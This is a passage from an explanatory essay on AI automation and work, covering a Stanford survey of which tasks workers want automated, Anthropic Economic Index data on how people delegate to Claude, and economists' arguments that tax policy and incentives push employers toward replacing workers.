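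The history of the startups also suggests that payroll forecasts have not pushed founders toward tasks workers don't want automated. The researchers counted newly funded Y Combinator companies in each zone from 2006 to April 2025 and found largely parallel trends, even as the number of AI startups soared. If the forecasts had influenced founders this way, the share of companies working on those tasks should have risen in the last few years. But the data end before Sequoia published its essay on selling finished work, so they would not show a later change.

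The matching method probably also misses the startups that matter most here, the ones that replace workers, which venture funds say they want. Accountants are the intended users of bookkeeping software sold to them, but not of a service that closes a client's books without an accountant. The researchers told the model to reject doubtful matches, so it probably rejected companies that offer such services. The study also doesn't separate assistance from labor substitution. If graphic designers don't want AI to create layouts, a startup that only helps them compare layouts could still count as a match with unwanted work.

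The workers' scores are imprecise too. The researchers collected 7,016 ratings and discarded some, leaving an average of at most about eight for each of the 844 tasks. Workers disagreed so much that differences between tasks explain only 5 percent of the variation left after accounting for people's backgrounds and attitudes. With eight ratings per task, those differences would explain only about 30 percent of the corresponding variation in the average scores, and the rest would depend on who happened to answer. Many tasks with averages near 3 are probably in the wrong zone, so founders could be somewhat favoring what workers want without it showing in the matches.

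Shao and colleagues checked the zones using 238 tasks with clearer ratings and found similar proportions. This supports the overall map, but they did not check the startups matched to the tasks.

Y Combinator is also a small part of the capital market. The study counts each company once, whether it raised $1 million or $1 billion, even though a few developers receive most American venture money. A better test would weight companies by how much they raised and separate products that assist workers from those that replace them.

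The experts' ratings are out of date, but this has little effect on the 41 percent. They rated mathematicians as one of only two occupations that mostly required continuous human involvement, and one mathematician in the survey called AI "useless at this moment". Few experts would agree now. However, an unwanted task that AI has since learned to do moves from Low Priority to Red Light, and both zones already count toward the 41 percent. If AI could do every task in the study, the Red Light Zone would grow from 31.6 to 44.2 percent of tasks, but the share of matches with unwanted work would stay at 41.0 percent.

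Even a much larger mismatch between what workers want and what startups build would not show that investors caused it, because workers rarely buy this software. An investor who funds an AI claims agent that claims handlers dislike may be correctly predicting that insurers will buy it.

### Surveys since 2025

Later researchers have reused the Stanford data more than they have repeated the survey. The study's website, Stanford SALT Lab's *Future of Work with AI Agents*, lists JobBench, a May 2026 benchmark that tests agents on work that professionals want to delegate. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, another 2026 paper, uses the workers' ratings to help weight the questions in an AI benchmark. Developers compete on benchmark scores, so if they adopt measures like these, they could build more products for the work people want to give up.

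Two 2026 surveys mostly match Shao et al.'s findings on which work people are willing to hand over to AI. *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* found that workers prefer to automate tasks they consider pointless, and think those tasks need less human involvement. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* asked 289 American adults about 45 situations at work and in everyday life. People who trusted the AI or expected to save money wanted more automation, while those who feared losing personal fulfillment wanted less.

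Participants in the second survey also distinguished between how much of a task the AI should do and who should have authority over it. Someone may want an AI to write a whole letter and still want to decide whether to send it. Many programmers already work this way with coding agents. A product with separate settings for each would suit these people better than one that only offers a choice between a drafting aid and an agent.

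These are only stated wishes. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) points out that preference surveys mostly examine what workers want AI to do, not what happens after an employer deploys it.

### How people use Claude

In its Economic Index, Anthropic publishes data on how people actually use Claude. It classifies a conversation as automated if the user gives Claude a task and adds little further input, and as augmented if the user and Claude work on the task together.

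Individuals' use of Claude through its website and apps has been split fairly evenly between automated and augmented use. Automated use briefly overtook augmented use in August 2025, at about 49 percent to 47. By November, Anthropic reported 52 percent augmented and 45 percent automated. In February 2026 the augmented share was 53 percent, according to PPC Land, a trade publication. Models improved a good deal over those six months, but individuals did not move toward delegating whole tasks in chat.

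Businesses delegate more to Claude, which they mostly use through an application programming interface (API) that lets their own software send it requests. Claims Journal (2025) reports that 77 percent of this use showed automation patterns. The share had fallen sharply by February 2026, but PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified, so businesses may not have changed their behavior.

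The latest edition, Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 Report* (2026), rates how much Claude decides for itself on a scale of 1 to 5, but doesn't update the split between automated and augmented use. Claude Code averaged 0.37 points higher than the chat app and Cowork. About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more when doing the same kind of work. For example, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of messages, while the median Claude Code session took one instruction.

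A difference in delegation remained when Anthropic compared conversations that used the same model, so the product seems to affect how much people delegate. If so, a developer can increase delegation by changing the product, and a rise doesn't prove that users already wanted to delegate more. But people may also choose Claude Code because they want to delegate.

Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 Claude users and linked their answers to their usage. Those who delegated most were the most optimistic about AI's effect on their pay, job security and the meaning of their work. When asked what they hoped for in ten years, over half described working alongside AI in meaningful jobs, and just over half wanted it to take over tedious work. These answers are close to the Stanford survey's findings, even though the Claude users surveyed use AI far more than most people.

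The sample is far from typical. About 30 percent of respondents work in computing and 23 percent in management, and only 12 percent are women. They were more worried about other people's jobs than their own. Ten percent thought they were likely to lose their job within a year, but over a third thought a junior colleague had a more than 60 percent chance of losing theirs. The people who benefit from delegating a task may therefore not be the people who used to be paid to do it.

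### Why business use can hide workers' wishes

Automated use made up 77 percent of business use, compared with about half of individual use. Part of the gap comes from the definition, since a request to translate a document counts as automated even if the person who made it checks every line. The gap is therefore not enough to conclude that employers want labor substitution and workers want assistance.

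In the insurance example, the drafting aid would probably count as automated business use, because the handler presses a button, the insurer's software requests a summary from Claude, and no conversation follows. She still decides the claim, but the data don't separate this use from an agent that decides the claim without her.

Business use is a poor measure of what workers want, because a manager or engineer usually decides how the company's software will use Claude. Suppose an insurer's system sends Claude 10,000 claims a day, while 100 handlers each have ten conversations with it. The system makes 91 percent of the requests, all as a result of one management decision. The data also leave out any handler who lost her job to the system.

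For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic conducted 66 interviews at 58 American businesses that use Claude, and heard about few layoffs but reduced hiring. Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, reports that automation ordered by senior management could make employees fear for their jobs and worry about surveillance. Some experts resisted, even though their employers needed their knowledge to make the systems work.

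Employees and employers also disagreed about who should benefit. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026) reports that, among AI uses with a clear benefit, 55 percent increased the company's output, 19 percent cut costs and 7 percent directly benefited employees. At one company, an executive found that employees didn't want to reveal that AI saved them ten hours a week, because they hoped to spend the time walking their dogs.

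Employees like these want automation as long as they control it and keep the time it saves. The Stanford survey asked workers to consider losing their own jobs, but it didn't ask what they would want if their employer used the time saved to hire fewer colleagues. If it had, many of the 46.1 percent of tasks they were willing to hand over might have scored lower. Anthropic chose the 58 companies for variety, so the percentages from those interviews don't represent American business as a whole.

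### The economic case that employers automate too much

Some economists argue that companies would automate too much even if workers' wishes and investors' forecasts played no part. *The Wrong Kind of AI?*, by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, explains that automation takes tasks away from workers but also makes production cheaper, which can increase demand for labor elsewhere. Technology can also create new tasks for people. Workers as a group lose when automation removes many tasks but lowers costs only slightly.

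Suppose a claims handler costs an insurer $70,000 a year and an AI agent that does the same work costs $68,000. The insurer saves $2,000 by replacing her, and she loses her job. If the agent costs $17,500, she still loses her job, but the insurer saves $52,500 that it can spend on something else or pass on to customers. Acemoglu and Restrepo worry about automation like the $68,000 agent, which is worthwhile for the employer but does little for anyone else.

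They give several reasons why markets might produce too much automation. Employers often pay more than a worker could earn elsewhere, so the wage they save by automating is larger than the gain to society. Researchers and companies also tend to follow whichever approach is already ahead, which leaves less money for technology that would make workers more useful. This resembles Alchian's account of firms copying successful ones, but here the copying can lead a whole industry away from better products.

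Erik Brynjolfsson, who co-wrote the Stanford survey, makes a related argument in *The Turing Trap* (2022). The title refers to Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can imitate a person. He argues that AI built to imitate people makes them easier to replace, so they lose bargaining power, and wealth and influence move to whoever owns the machines. In his view, people remain indispensable when AI helps them do new things, so they can demand a share of what it produces.

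He thinks that technologists, executives and policymakers all have excessive incentives to automate. Matching human performance gives researchers a clear goal, and executives can replace a person with a machine more easily than they can redesign the whole job. Investors have a similar reason to prefer replacement, because an existing salary is easier to put into a forecast than the value of work nobody has done before.

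Economists have measured the tax part of this case. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo argue in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* that the United States taxes labor too heavily compared with capital. According to Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers*, they put the effective rate at 25 percent on labor and about 5 percent on equipment, software and structures over the past 20 years. Brookings' *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation?* puts the labor rate above 28.5 percent. One cause of the gap is bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct much of an investment from its taxable profit immediately instead of over the investment's useful life.

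Suppose a worker would do a job for $60,000 after tax. If wages are taxed at 25 percent, the employer has to pay $80,000. A machine that costs $75,000 to provide would cost the employer about $78,900 if it is taxed at 5 percent, so the employer buys the machine. Society then spends $75,000 to replace someone who would have done the work for $60,000. If both tax rates were 25 percent, the machine would cost the employer $100,000 and the worker would keep her job.

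Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that moving from the tax system of the 2010s to the best possible taxes on labor and capital would raise employment by 4.02 percent. That would be about 6.4 million more jobs, based on the roughly 160 million on American payrolls today. More modest reforms would raise employment by 1.14 to 1.96 percent. These are estimates of what tax reform might achieve, not of how many jobs automation has destroyed.

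The argument applies less well to AI agents than to factory machines. An insurer usually rents an agent and deducts the fee from its taxable profit, just as it deducts wages. The low tax on capital benefits agents indirectly, by making data centers cheaper, while the vendor still pays its engineers taxed wages. Cheaper computing also benefits drafting aids, so the tax system rewards any software that saves labor, whether or not a person approves each step.

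This explanation gives investors a smaller role than the theory of capital-market selection does. If taxes make it cheaper for an insurer to replace its claims handlers, an investor who values an AI agent company by the handlers' salaries understands the insurer's incentives correctly. Her money helps the agent reach the market sooner, but the bias toward replacing workers would exist without it.

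### Gains to consumers and new tasks

BloombergQuint's *To Protect Good Jobs, End Tax Breaks for Job-Killing Technology* reports economists' view that the supply of capital and the supply of labor respond to taxes to a fairly similar degree. If they are right, there is little reason to tax capital at a fifth of the rate on labor. The usual argument for taxing capital lightly is that companies invest much less when taxes rise, which makes everyone poorer. If investment does respond much more strongly than labor, raising taxes on it could hurt workers more by lowering productivity than it helps them by protecting jobs.

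Workers' wishes also don't reflect the interests of the people who pay for the work. Suppose the insurer replaces its $70,000 handler with the $17,500 agent, service stays as good, and competition forces it to pass all the savings on to its 1,000 policyholders. Each policyholder saves $52.50 a year. Their combined gain of $52,500 exceeds the handler's loss if her next job pays more than $17,500. With the $68,000 agent, each policyholder saves $2, and her next job would have to pay more than $68,000 for the gains to exceed her loss.

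Automation that workers dislike can therefore still benefit society, so the Red Light Zone is not a reliable list of products to avoid. But nothing in this example requires the policyholders to compensate the handler. The vendor may also keep the saving for years, since venture funds value agents on the assumption that vendors can charge a large part of the replaced worker's salary.

The other main reply is that people displaced from one task move to others, including some that don't exist yet. Tax Foundation objects that Acemoglu and his coauthors count the work that self-checkout machines take over from cashiers but omit whatever productive work the cashiers do afterwards. The Stanford survey has a similar limitation because it relies on O*NET, which lists existing tasks and can't include jobs that AI might create.

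Some evidence of new tasks appeared in 2026. Faisal reports that about half the output-raising uses of AI described in Anthropic's interviews improved products and services or created new ones. Some companies gave employees responsibility for a whole process, or moved them to work that AI couldn't do, such as sales judgment and strategic decisions. This is closer to the technology Acemoglu and Restrepo want than to what they fear, although most of the companies also said they were hiring less.

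*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes a new kind of work at Anthropic. By August 2026, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even nontechnical employees would need half the week to read everything their agents produced, so they had started building tools to monitor them. The paper calls this "meta-work", and people do it because agents work alone for so long.

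The people who lost the old work may not get the new work. Anthropic has been hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff, and its managers now look more for autonomy and judgment than for skill in carrying out tasks. Young programmers usually develop that judgment by doing the kind of work that agents now do. Anthropic was also growing very fast, which made it easier to find new tasks for existing employees than it would be at an insurer that handles the same number of claims every year.
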